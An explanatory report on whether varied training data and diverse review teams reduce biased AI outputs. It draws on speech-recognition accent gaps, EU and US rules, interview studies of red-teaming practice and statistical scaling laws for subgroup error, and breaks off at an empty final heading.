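# Diverse training samples and diverse review teams as safeguards against biased AI outputs: what the evidence shows

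## Biased outputs and the two safeguards

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often work better for some groups of people than for others, and some of their outputs insult, stereotype or leave out whole groups. Two commonly proposed safeguards are to train and test systems on data from varied groups, and to have people from varied backgrounds build the systems, rate their answers and deliberately try to make them fail. These safeguards act at different points in development, and either can work where the other fails.

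Several doctors' surgeries in South Yorkshire, England, use an AI receptionist called Emma, which answers the phone, asks callers what they need and sends staff a written request. In *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patients' watchdog, Healthwatch Doncaster, the most common complaint is that Emma struggles with the Yorkshire accent. One patient could not make her answers understood in four calls. When recognition fails, the system asks callers to spell words out, sometimes in the alpha-bravo-charlie alphabet, which few people know. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) names the maker as QuantumLoopAI and quotes a patient who hung up and gave up on booking an appointment. Other patients, especially younger ones, prefer Emma to the old phone queue. Healthwatch Doncaster heard mostly from people who had had trouble with Emma,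 so its report can't be used to estimate how often the system fails.

If QuantumLoopAI had gathered thousands of correctly transcribed recordings of South Yorkshire callers, training on them could have changed how the software turns those voices into text. Using the recordings only to test the software would have exposed the problem before any surgery switched the system on, without changing the software.

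A more diverse review team might have caught a different problem. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman recovering from a stroke who needed the speakerphone because she could hold the handset with only one hand. Emma asked her not to use it. Training on more Yorkshire speech would not have removed that instruction, but a tester with the same disability would probably have run into it on the first call, though someone would still have had to rewrite the script.

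### Wrong answers and demeaning ones

A biased output is one that is systematically less accurate for one group, or that demeans, stereotypes or omits it. Every speech recogniser makes some errors, but they indicate bias when they are concentrated in one subgroup, meaning a part of the population that shares a trait such as sex, ethnicity, age, language or place. The performance gap is the difference in a model's error rate between two subgroups. A recogniser that fails on 5% of recordings from one subgroup and 25% from another has a performance gap of 20 percentage points.

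*Back to the Communities* (2025), which deals with image generators, calls this a quality-of-service harm, in which developers optimise a system for one group and it performs poorly for others. It distinguishes this from representational harm, which lies in how a system portrays people. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, divide such portrayals into three kinds. Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and treats the supposed trait as a mark of truly belonging. Flattering stereotypes count too. Demeaning also sets a group apart, but does so to lower its status and does not make the trait a test of membership. Erasure disregards real differences, as in the statement that bisexuality does not exist. In an example of stereotyping from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's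 *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), ChatGPT-5 often completed the sentence "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", the name of a historically oppressed caste in India.

A system can be accurate in one respect and biased in another. University of Washington researchers had speech models score English speakers as if for interviews and language tests. The models rated Chinese and Nigerian speakers below American and British ones even when everyone read the same script (Schlosser, 2026, *Accent bias*). The models' comments also described some of those speakers as hard to understand, despite the models having transcribed their words accurately (何, 2026, *最新研究：頂尖語音 AI 模型評分存偏見 美英口音最高分*), so a developer who checked only the transcripts would have missed the bias.

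This distinction determines what each safeguard can be expected to do. A recording has roughly one correct transcript, so developers can count errors, add training examples and count again. The sentence about the sewage cleaner has no correct ending. A training set that perfectly mirrored the written record of Indian society might still carry the association, and somebody has to judge the completion objectionable before anyone tries to change it. Training data is therefore more relevant to accuracy, and reviewers are more relevant to portrayals. The two overlap, though, because transcribing a caller with a broad Yorkshire accent also requires a person who can understand the accent.

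### How examples and ratings shape a model

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. In the simplest kind of training, a program runs an example through the model, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this millions of times. The aim is usually to lower the average error over all the examples, so a subgroup that supplies one example in a hundred has roughly a hundredth of the weight in that average. This low weight reduces accuracy on the subgroup less when the patterns that work for the majority also work for the subgroup.

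Some varieties of a language make up very little of the training data. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) describes the collections used to train modern speech recognisers as heavily concentrated on a few dominant varieties within English and Mandarin. It includes the 680,000 hours of audio that OpenAI used to train its recogniser, Whisper, among these collections.

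A model can also learn bias from the answers it is trained to reproduce. A rater (some papers say annotator) is a person who labels or scores data or model outputs. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants, warn that prejudiced scores and rankings in the training data become the model's "ground truth", the answers it treats as correct. One of their examples is a filter for job applications that learns from past hiring in which white men predominated. An employer could add thousands of women's applications to that data, but if managers had wrongly rejected those women, the additions would only strengthen the model's tendency to reject women.

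Raters can influence a chatbot's outputs in a second way, by comparing its answers. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings. Typically, the model writes two answers to the same request and raters choose the better one. A common method then trains a separate scoring model to predict the raters' choices and adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. Other methods make answers like the preferred ones more probable without using a scoring model.

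Raters disagree, so the developer also needs an aggregation rule, a way of turning several people's ratings into one label or training signal. This rule can cancel the effect of recruiting varied raters. Suppose five people judge a joke about Dalits. Four see nothing wrong with it, and the fifth, who is Dalit, finds it degrading. A majority vote records the joke as acceptable, as it would have without the fifth rater. If an objection counts as 1 and no objection as 0, the average is 0.2. Keeping all five ratings preserves the disagreement, but the developer must still decide what the model should do about it.

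### Training data and test data

Before release, developers measure a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or recordings with known answers. They try to keep benchmarks out of the training data, because a model can score well on examples it was trained on without handling new ones any better. Varied test data can reveal a gap in a model's performance but, unlike varied training data, can't change the model. The developer may then close the gap, tolerate it or ignore it.

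Testing still matters for later versions of a model. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compare benchmarks to software regression tests, which programmers rerun after a change to check that nothing has got worse. If no benchmark includes an accent, a new version of a recogniser can handle it worse than the old one did without anybody at the company noticing. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 benchmark evaluations in the technical reports for ten families of speech recognition models. Mainstream US English was never missing, but 12 of the evaluations took some account of accent diversity.

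Benchmarks also miss whatever their makers did not think of. Developers therefore employ red teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful output so that the faults can be fixed. Auditors may also run their own tests, before or long after release.

### Representative and balanced samples

"Varied data" can mean a representative sample or a balanced one. In a representative sample, each subgroup has the same share as in the population the model will serve. In a balanced sample, all subgroups have equal shares.

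In a hypothetical national telephone service, 10% of callers have a Yorkshire accent. The service's speech recogniser fails on 25% of recordings from those callers and 5% of recordings from everyone else. The developer can test it on at most 1,000 recordings, each from a different person.

| Test sample | Yorkshire recordings | Other recordings | Overall error rate | Margin of error on the Yorkshire rate |
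|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 100 | 900 | 7% | about ±8.5 points |
| Balanced | 500 | 500 | 15% | about ±3.8 points |

The model and its 20-point performance gap are the same in both rows, and only the average differs. The 7% is the better forecast of how often the service will fail across the country, but it hides the gap. The balanced sample's 15% describes no real population of callers, but its larger number of Yorkshire recordings gives a more precise estimate of the error rate for Yorkshire speakers (the margins are for 95% confidence). Having too few speakers in a subgroup can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is, or make one appear where none exists. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) discusses a test set in which speakers aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group, and attributes this to poor balancing,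 since nothing about that age would explain it.

In training, the choice changes the examples the model learns from, not just a reported number. With 1,000 training recordings, a balanced sample raises the number of Yorkshire recordings from 100 to 500 and reduces the number from everyone else from 900 to 500.

Neither kind of sample can safely be reused in a different place. If nine in ten callers at a surgery in Rotherham have Yorkshire accents, the same recogniser will fail on 23% of recordings there, even though its error rate for each subgroup is unchanged. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) makes the general point that a sample that represents one population does not show how the model will perform in a different one.

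Balancing several traits at once is also hard. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and two accents make 100 combinations, which leaves ten recordings for each. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that could balance only one trait at a time for this reason. They also found that researchers use "representative" loosely. Some mean a miniature of the population, the sense used above, while others mean that every relevant group appears, in whatever proportion. A rule that requires only "representative data" could therefore permit one Yorkshire recording, 100 or 500.

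### From varied reviewers to better outputs

A review team is everyone who judges a model before or after release: raters, red teamers, auditors and developers. The case for a diverse review team depends on four linked claims.

1. Members from different subgroups judge the same outputs differently.
2. Because of that, they notice different harms.
3. Developers act on what they notice, and the model changes.
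4. The outputs improve for the people who receive them.

Each link needs its own evidence, because one can be true when the next is false. Two raters may disagree about how offensive a joke is and still report identical lists of faults. Testing the second link therefore requires comparing the faults found by a diverse team with those found by an equally large team of similar people, because more testers tend to find more faults whoever they are.

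The third link depends more on organisation than on insight. Healthwatch Doncaster writes that Emma improves only if somebody at the surgery reads the system's output, spots errors, reports them, asks for changes and checks that they worked, which it reckons is a full-time job. Perceptive reviewers and raters have no effect on the model if nobody reads the reviewers' reports or a majority vote overrides the raters' scores.

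Evidence for the last link has to come from outputs after the change, with separate results for each subgroup, because a fix for one can make things worse for another. It also has to cover outcomes. Leslie and colleagues define an output as the immediate result a system generates and an outcome as what then happens to the person. One of Emma's callers, who was in serious pain, could not make the system understand her, was told to go to accident and emergency, and hung up. Healthwatch Doncaster notes that the figures the surgery sees count her call as answered.

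## What laws, standards and developers require, and what they record

The European Union legally requires varied data for some AI systems but covers team diversity only in voluntary codes. In the United States, the best-known federal framework recommends diverse teams but is not binding, and the White House has told the agency responsible for it to remove the framework's references to diversity.

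### The EU rule on data

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, education or decisions about public benefits, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. The duties on data fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name.

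The European Commission's *Article 10* (consolidated text as at 27 July 2026) requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and must reflect the place and setting of that use. A provider whose hiring software scores recorded interviews in Naples would probably struggle to defend a data set containing only speakers from Milan.

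The article sets no minimum number of people, no required share for any subgroup and no maximum performance gap. If it applied to the telephone service described earlier, the provider could defend using either 100 or 500 Yorkshire recordings in 1,000, but would struggle to show that a single recording met the requirement for suitable statistical properties. A provider may also meet the criteria with several data sets taken together, so one can fill gaps in another.

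Compliance therefore depends largely on what the provider does and writes down. The provider must examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, take "appropriate measures" against them, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. It must demonstrate all this to the authorities in its technical documentation. A regulator could more easily fault a provider that never looked for a gap than one that found a gap, narrowed it somewhat and recorded why it stopped there.

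Article 10 also requires providers to manage annotation and labelling, but it sets no requirements for who does the labelling. *Recital 67*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends the call for representative data to "the labels" without explaining what a representative label would be. It is unclear whether that would rule out the hiring data described earlier, in which the labels were managers' prejudiced rejections.

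None of this is yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems classed by their use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities, and the burden on companies was heavier than expected. The missing standards matter here because they are the most likely source of a precise definition of "sufficiently representative".

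A provider that lawfully put one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. So in December 2026 there is no enforcement record from which to judge whether Article 10 reduces bias, and there won't be one for at least a year.

### Permission to record sensitive traits

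A developer can't measure a performance gap between ethnic groups without knowing, or guessing, which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions, but not age or sex. In exceptional cases, the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The July 2026 regulation moved that permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI systems and models. To explain the extension, the European Union gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could in practice shut some groups out of a public service.

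A developer may use these data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate. It must limit access, keep the data from third parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion can hinder the regression tests described earlier, because a developer that has deleted the ethnicity labels cannot rerun the same comparison on its next model.

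In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended that the permission cover only strictly necessary processing, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict-necessity test and states that, for the newly added organisations, the permission creates no obligation to look for bias. The legislators meant it to be available from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, so that providers could prepare well before any duty to check for these kinds of bias takes effect.

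### Diverse teams in EU and US rules

The EU's provision on diverse development teams binds only public authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, the Commission's AI Office and the member states must facilitate voluntary codes of conduct for all AI systems, but companies do not have to sign them. A code may cover "inclusive and diverse development teams", and a passage of the preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya adds "gender balance".

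The codes are supposed to contain clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress, so signatories would comply by meeting whatever targets they had chosen. An obvious indicator is the share of women among a company's engineers, but the company could reach its target without any of those women reviewing an output. The term "development teams" also does not clearly cover the contractors who rate answers or attack models, unless a code's drafters include them.

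The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for organisations of every size and sector. Govern 3.1 of the framework recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about an AI system's risks throughout the system's life. Diversity here includes discipline, experience and expertise as well as demographics, so a statistician, a lawyer and a nurse of the same age, sex and ethnicity could arguably qualify. The framework sets no quota and doesn't call for evidence that the team caught any problems.

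In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan also demanded that AI bought by the government reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports both demands. Slides from NIST (2026) dated March still listed the deletion as a task. In December NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, renamed the SI (superintelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. The draft keeps the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Until NIST finalizes the draft, a company citing Govern 3.1 is relying on a voluntary recommendation in an edition that is being replaced.

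### A standard for health data

Health researchers have instead asked mainly for openness about what a data set contains. STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham in England, published 29 consensus recommendations in December 2024. Under these recommendations, people who compile health data should describe which groups are present, which are missing or under-represented, and why. People who build or test AI with the data should identify the groups at risk of worse results, compare the system's performance across them, and report any differences.

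The recommendations are not binding by themselves, though a journal, research funder or regulator could require compliance. Complying would mainly mean documenting the data and reporting results by subgroup. A collection of skin photographs with hardly any dark-skinned patients could meet the documentation recommendations if its compilers described the shortage properly, and the next developer would then know not to rely on it for those patients. Documentation is a more modest aim than representative data, but an outsider can check it more easily than whether data are "sufficiently representative".

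### Reasons for and against requiring them

The EU regulates data for the sake of performance and safety as well as to prevent discrimination. The preamble to its law links good data to a system that works as its provider intends, so even a company indifferent to fairness has a reason to care. The practical argument for varied reviewers is that some judgments need local knowledge. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with people who compile data sets, gives the example of a labeller who knows a region's architecture and so labels photographs of its buildings much better than an outsider does. This supports hiring people who know the subject, which only sometimes means hiring people of a particular ethnicity or sex.

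Opponents object for different reasons. The White House objects to the government promoting diversity through technical guidance at all, and evidence that diverse teams find more faults would not by itself resolve that objection. Companies object to the cost. EU legislators accepted that complaint in part and changed the timetable, but they kept the data quality criteria. Privacy authorities worry about what a developer might do with a file recording everyone's ethnicity.

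Some of the curators also raised technical objections. One pointed out to Zhao and colleagues that the world in which a model will work is itself imbalanced, so an artificially balanced data set may prepare it badly. Another said that it is difficult to balance several traits at once. These objections apply to a rule requiring equal shares of each group, but much less to one requiring developers to measure and report each subgroup's error rate.

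### What developers disclose about reviewers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, is one of the fuller public accounts of a red team, though it is already old. It describes attacks by 324 American crowdworkers, 115 of whom answered questions about their backgrounds. Roughly half of those 115 were women, and most were white. The figures leave out nearly two-thirds of the workers, and because Anthropic had no comparison team, there is no way to tell from them whether a different group would have found other faults.

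The dataset those crowdworkers produced, which has about 38,000 items, has outlasted the models they attacked. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among four widely used red-teaming datasets. A laboratory that reuses such a dataset also adopts its makers' judgments about what was worth trying, whatever the make-up of its own staff.

Later disclosures have tended to describe the range of languages and countries that testers represent. System cards are the reports developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI's August 2024 card for GPT-4o lists more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. These figures are some evidence that people tested the model in languages other than English, but they don't show how many testers were elderly or disabled, or which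 tester found which fault. Without that information, nobody outside the company can connect the team's make-up to what it found.

Developers may not have this information. Many hire raters through outside vendors, and curators told Zhao and colleagues that vendors may refuse to reveal workers' demographic details or location. One curator could not get exact pay figures because the vendor treated them as confidential. Another said that some attributes of annotators' lives "might even be illegal to ask about in a particular country". That is one practitioner's understanding of the law, and the rules vary. EU law, for example, restricts the collection of ethnicity and health data but permits it in defined circumstances, such as with a person's explicit consent. Still, a company that recruits raters in a dozen countries can't assume that one questionnaire will be lawful in all of them, and a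 standard that required a full demographic table might require data the company can't legally collect.

### What practitioners say they do

The Zhao study draws on 30 interviews between November 2023 and March 2024 with people who had compiled at least one data set intended to be fair. Even this committed group, mostly from North America and Europe, described falling well short of their aims. Images from India, Japan and the United States were plentiful online, but those from the Middle East and Africa were scarce. Collecting new images in small or poor regions could mean supplying smartphones and paying local people. One curator could not find enough medical experts to label X-rays and similar scans at $75 to $100 an hour. Another recalled clients asking why they should care about the last 1% of customers if the other 99% would be fine.

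Some diversity is lost after a varied group has done its work. Curators complained that majority voting can stifle minority opinions on subjective questions, yet academic reviewers treat low agreement between annotators as a sign of poor data. One curator described quality filters that discarded African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it did not look like perfect English. A developer could truthfully report collecting those texts even though the model was never trained on them.

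People who make and use red-teaming data pay little attention to how they choose reviewers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 of them in eight countries, all with a background in computer science. Eight had people check at least some of the results, recruiting students, colleagues or workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Most participants reported no particular criteria for choosing annotators. One described his annotators as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. None of the participants had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, although one volunteered that the field could use scholars from the humanities and social sciences.

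This affects what gets tested. To test models for prejudice against stigmatised groups, one team collected stigmas by asking people and reading the literature, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That step could easily exclude a stigma that matters mainly in India, such as the one attached to Dalits. The interviewers also noticed that participants usually assessed risks to a generic user and seldom considered particular groups such as children or older people.

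Teams also rely less on human reviewers when there is too much output to read. One participant had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, far too many for his team to read, and many researchers now use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. In those cases, the diversity of the human team matters only to the extent that its judgments were used to build or check the model. Of the 22 participants, 15 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so their accounts are weak evidence about the largest AI companies.

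*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study of red teaming in China, shows more of company practice. It is based on 15 formal interviews, which followed two earlier ones that helped shape the questions. Ten of the 17 people interviewed worked for technology companies. Their average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

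A woman at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that men had originally made up most of the team that tested for AI-generated pornography. Some found the work distressing and moved or resigned, and managers gradually gave it to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. In a table of staff by sex, the company would appear to be diversifying its reviewers. By her account, the managers were trying to reduce staff turnover and had not asked whether women would recognise harms that men had missed. One person's story can't establish how common this is, but it shows that a head count may reveal little about why people hold their jobs or what they are allowed to test.

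Several interviewees worked within limits that would have constrained any team. One tested a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, supplied by official agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. An engineer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, which was enough to avoid the regulator's attention. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers built the product, when a serious finding would be expensive to act on.

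In one such case, red teamers attacking weather-forecasting software got into its back end and paused the sensors that fed the AI. Managers at first enjoyed the fake disaster reports the team produced and considered using them for publicity. When they realized how serious the flaw was, they ordered the attacks to stop, and the defending engineers had no way to fix it. The company could still have accurately recorded that it had commissioned a red team. Documents and interviews of this kind can show that a rule existed or that a company adopted a measure, and sometimes why the measure failed. To find out whether more varied data or reviewers make a model less biased, someone has to change one of them, hold everything else constant and compare the outputs.

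## Statistical theory: when a subgroup's share of the data matters

Statisticians can predict part of what such a comparison should find before anyone trains a model. More examples from a subgroup usually reduce the model's error on that subgroup, but each extra example tends to help less than the last, and some error may remain however many the developer adds. This theory applies to accuracy but not to demeaning or stereotyped portrayals.

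### How a low average error can leave a subgroup behind

Suppose a phone system has to predict how long callers pause mid-answer, so that it doesn't interrupt them. Most callers pause for one second, but 5% of them, who have a speech impairment, pause for three. If the system must use one number for everybody, and the developer trains it to minimise the average squared error, it will predict the weighted average, 1.1 seconds. That is 0.1 seconds too long for most callers and 1.9 seconds too short for the rest, whom it will keep interrupting.

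Training on a balanced sample would change the prediction to 2 seconds, which is wrong by one second for everyone. This would remove the gap but make the prediction worse for 95% of callers. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) derives the same pull towards the majority for linear models, which fit the majority's pattern more closely as the minority's share of the training data falls.

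The developer can avoid the compromise by adding an input that distinguishes the two kinds of caller, so the model can learn a separate number for each. But the model must then learn the three-second pause from very few people. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, the number of minority examples limits how well any training method can perform. Giving those examples extra weight increases their influence on the model, but adds no information about people who are missing from the data.

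Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, show that if badly served users leave, their subgroup supplies less of the data for the next version, which can then serve it even worse. Even a model that was fair at first can become unfair this way. The researchers instead propose minimising the worst error over all populations close to the one in the data, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which subgroup.

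### A scaling law for subgroup error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a subgroup's error as the sum of three terms:

error_g = a·n_g^(−p) + b·n^(−q) + c_g

Here g is the subgroup, n_g is the number of training examples from it, and n is the number from all subgroups. The coefficients a and b set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents p and q set how fast those terms shrink as the data grow. The last term, c_g, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. The law is approximate and applies once a subgroup has some minimum number of examples. In the paper's general version, a and b can also differ between subgroups.

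For a speech recogniser, the first term might reflect how Yorkshire callers pronounce their vowels, which it can learn only from Yorkshire recordings. The second might reflect skills it can learn from anyone's recordings, such as ignoring traffic noise.

Rolf and colleagues derive this form exactly in a simple case. A linear model predicts an outcome from d features, whose weights are the same for every subgroup, plus a constant for each subgroup. Its expected squared error is v × (1 + 1/n_g + a term proportional to d/n), where v is random variation that the features can't predict, so more data can't bring the error below v. The 1/n_g term comes from estimating the subgroup's constant, which requires the subgroup's own n_g examples. All n examples help to estimate the shared weights, which gives the d/n term.

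### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer can afford 20,000 training examples from groups A and B together. For both groups a = 3, b = 2 and p = q = 0.5, but the floor is 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B. With 1,000 examples from B, the error for B is 3/√1,000 + 2/√20,000 + 0.05, which is about 0.095 + 0.014 + 0.05, or 15.9%.

| Examples from B | Examples from A | Error for B | Error for A | Gap |
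|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19,000 | 15.9% | 5.6% | 10.3 points |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 11.2% | 5.8% | 5.4 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.4% | 6.4% | 3.0 points |

Swapping the first 3,000 examples from A to B narrows the gap by 4.9 points, and swapping the next 6,000 narrows it by only 2.4. When the sample is balanced, the first two terms are the same for both groups, so the remaining 3 points are the difference between the floors. Doubling or tripling a balanced sample would reduce both error rates but not that difference.

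The developer could still close the gap by using more examples from B than from A. With about 16,800 from B and 3,200 from A, both groups would have an error of 8.7%. Compared with the balanced sample, that is 0.7 percentage points lower for B and 2.3 points higher for A.

If the developer adds data instead of swapping it, keeping all 19,000 examples from A and buying 9,000 more from B, the errors fall to 5.4% for A and 9.2% for B. Both groups have lower error than with the balanced sample of 20,000, but the gap between them is larger, at 3.8 points. A regulator who looked only at the gap would prefer the model trained on the balanced sample, even though it is less accurate for both groups.

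Even a developer who cares only about average error benefits from some extra data from a small subgroup. Rolf and colleagues show that, under their law, each subgroup's best share of the training data is proportional to (its population share × a)^(1/(p+1)). If B makes up 5% of users in the example, average error is lowest when B supplies about 12% of the data, or 2,460 examples. Below that share, a few more examples from B reduce average error more than a few more from A, despite B's small weight in the average, because A already has so many that adding more helps little.

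The exact mix often matters little. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a theoretical model with four subgroups to calculate accuracy for 117,649 training mixes, weighting each subgroup equally in the test. The balanced mix scored 92.1%, and the best tenth of the mixes, some of them far from balanced, scored at least 91.8%.

The case for equal numbers is stronger when one model must serve groups whose outcomes are predicted by very different characteristics. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) analyses a lender that must use one linear formula for two groups. If the lender already knows how applicants' characteristics are distributed, it should collect more repayment records from the group whose errors it weights more heavily and whose characteristics vary more. If it must learn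 those distributions from the same records, and the characteristics that predict default differ markedly between the groups, it should move towards equal numbers, although these don't guarantee equal errors.

### How well the law fits real data

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, letting the exponents differ by subgroup. In a dataset of photographs, a was about 3.6 for animals and 2.6 for vehicles, and p was about 0.5 for both. These values are close to the invented example, but b and both floors were almost zero. For older patients in a collection of skin photographs, p was only 0.2. Halving the first term takes four times as many examples when p is 0.5, and 32 times as many when it is 0.2.

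These estimates are unstable. Among book reviews, the fitted floor was 0.41 for history books and practically zero for fantasy, but the standard deviation of the fantasy estimate was 0.72. The team also tried using the law to plan data collection. They drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 reviews and used each one to estimate what share one genre should have in a new set of 40,000. The estimates ranged from almost zero to 82%. The law is therefore more useful for understanding the shape of the curve than for choosing each group's share of the data.

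Its second term also rests on the assumption that more data help, whatever their source. In the skin collection, one source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Removing that source improved the model's score on images from the other sources from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Research on language models suggests that the benefit of other groups' data depends on which groups it comes from. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024), changing the share of Germanic text hardly affected a model's error on Romance languages, but two groups that both contained Indic languages helped each other. *ATLAS* (2025) accordingly gives a separate weight to each language that might help, instead of using a single count of all examples. A developer with little Punjabi text might therefore gain more from adding Hindi text than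 from adding the same amount of German.

### What sets the floor

A subgroup can have a higher error floor because its measurements are noisier, useful features are missing, or labels are wrong. For example, a recording over a poor phone line may not contain the consonant that distinguishes two words, and adding more such recordings won't restore it.

Blattner and Nelson (*How Costly is Noise?*, 2021) found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files contain little information, not because the scoring model fits them badly. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in mortgage approval rates by about half. Adding information about each borrower could achieve that, but adding more borrowers with equally sparse files wouldn't.

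Biased labels, such as the managers' prejudiced rejections described earlier, can widen a gap directly. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained models to identify people earning over $50,000 and tested them on unaltered census data. With the original training data, the share of high earners correctly identified was 8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised that gap to 9 points, and removing all of them raised it to 21. Keeping all the women but relabelling a fifth of the high-earning ones as low earners also produced a 21-point gap.

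The damage depends on how well the other features predict group membership. In the census data they predicted sex almost perfectly, so the model could learn to give women lower scores. In two datasets where the features predicted ethnicity only weakly, even relabelling every positive example from the disadvantaged group as negative did not significantly widen the gap.

Ceccon and colleagues also argue that, once a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, the group may be better off left out of training. The gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, but the difference exceeded its standard deviation in only one. The evidence that bad labels do harm is much stronger than the evidence that leaving the group out helps. The test labels in these comparisons were also sound, whereas a developer who tests against the same prejudiced labels used in training may see no gap.

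### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to decide what a developer should collect. They imagine training the same kind of model many times on different random samples, and split each group's expected error into three parts:

- Noise is the error of the best possible predictor that uses the available features.
- Bias is the error that comes from the typical trained model departing from that best predictor. This is the statistical meaning of the word, narrower than "biased output".
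- Variance is the error that comes from individual trained models departing from the typical one, because each saw a different sample.

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|, where N, B and V are the noise, bias and variance for each group. If the variance differs, the developer needs more examples from the group with the higher variance. If the bias differs, the developer needs a more flexible model, since a straight line can't fit two differently curved patterns however many data points there are. If the noise differs, the developer needs new features. In the scaling law, variance belongs mainly to the terms that shrink as data is added, while noise and any bias that remains with unlimited data make up the floor.

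Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets more information or has extra bias or variance. The hypothetical developer who trained on 16,800 examples from B added variance, by using so few examples from A that the extra error offset B's higher error floor.

In the paper's census example, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners by 40%. But the model also wrongly classed 11.1% of low-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of low-earning women, and the fitted curves predicted that this gap would remain at about 8 percentage points even with unlimited data. For ratings of books by male and female authors, the curves suggested that sampling more of the less represented sex could remove the gap. Both forecasts extrapolate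 beyond the data.

The same team found that, among executives and managers, the income model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, so adding a feature that divides managerial jobs more finely might help. In a model predicting deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error even though they made up only 3% of the records, compared with 71% for white patients. A group's share of the data is a poor guide to its error when the groups also differ in how predictable their outcomes are.

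In practice, the split is hard to measure. A developer can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but has no general way to estimate the noise. Men's incomes were noisier than women's by all three methods tried, but the upper limit on the men's noise was 4%, 19% or 29%, depending on the method.

### Latent separability

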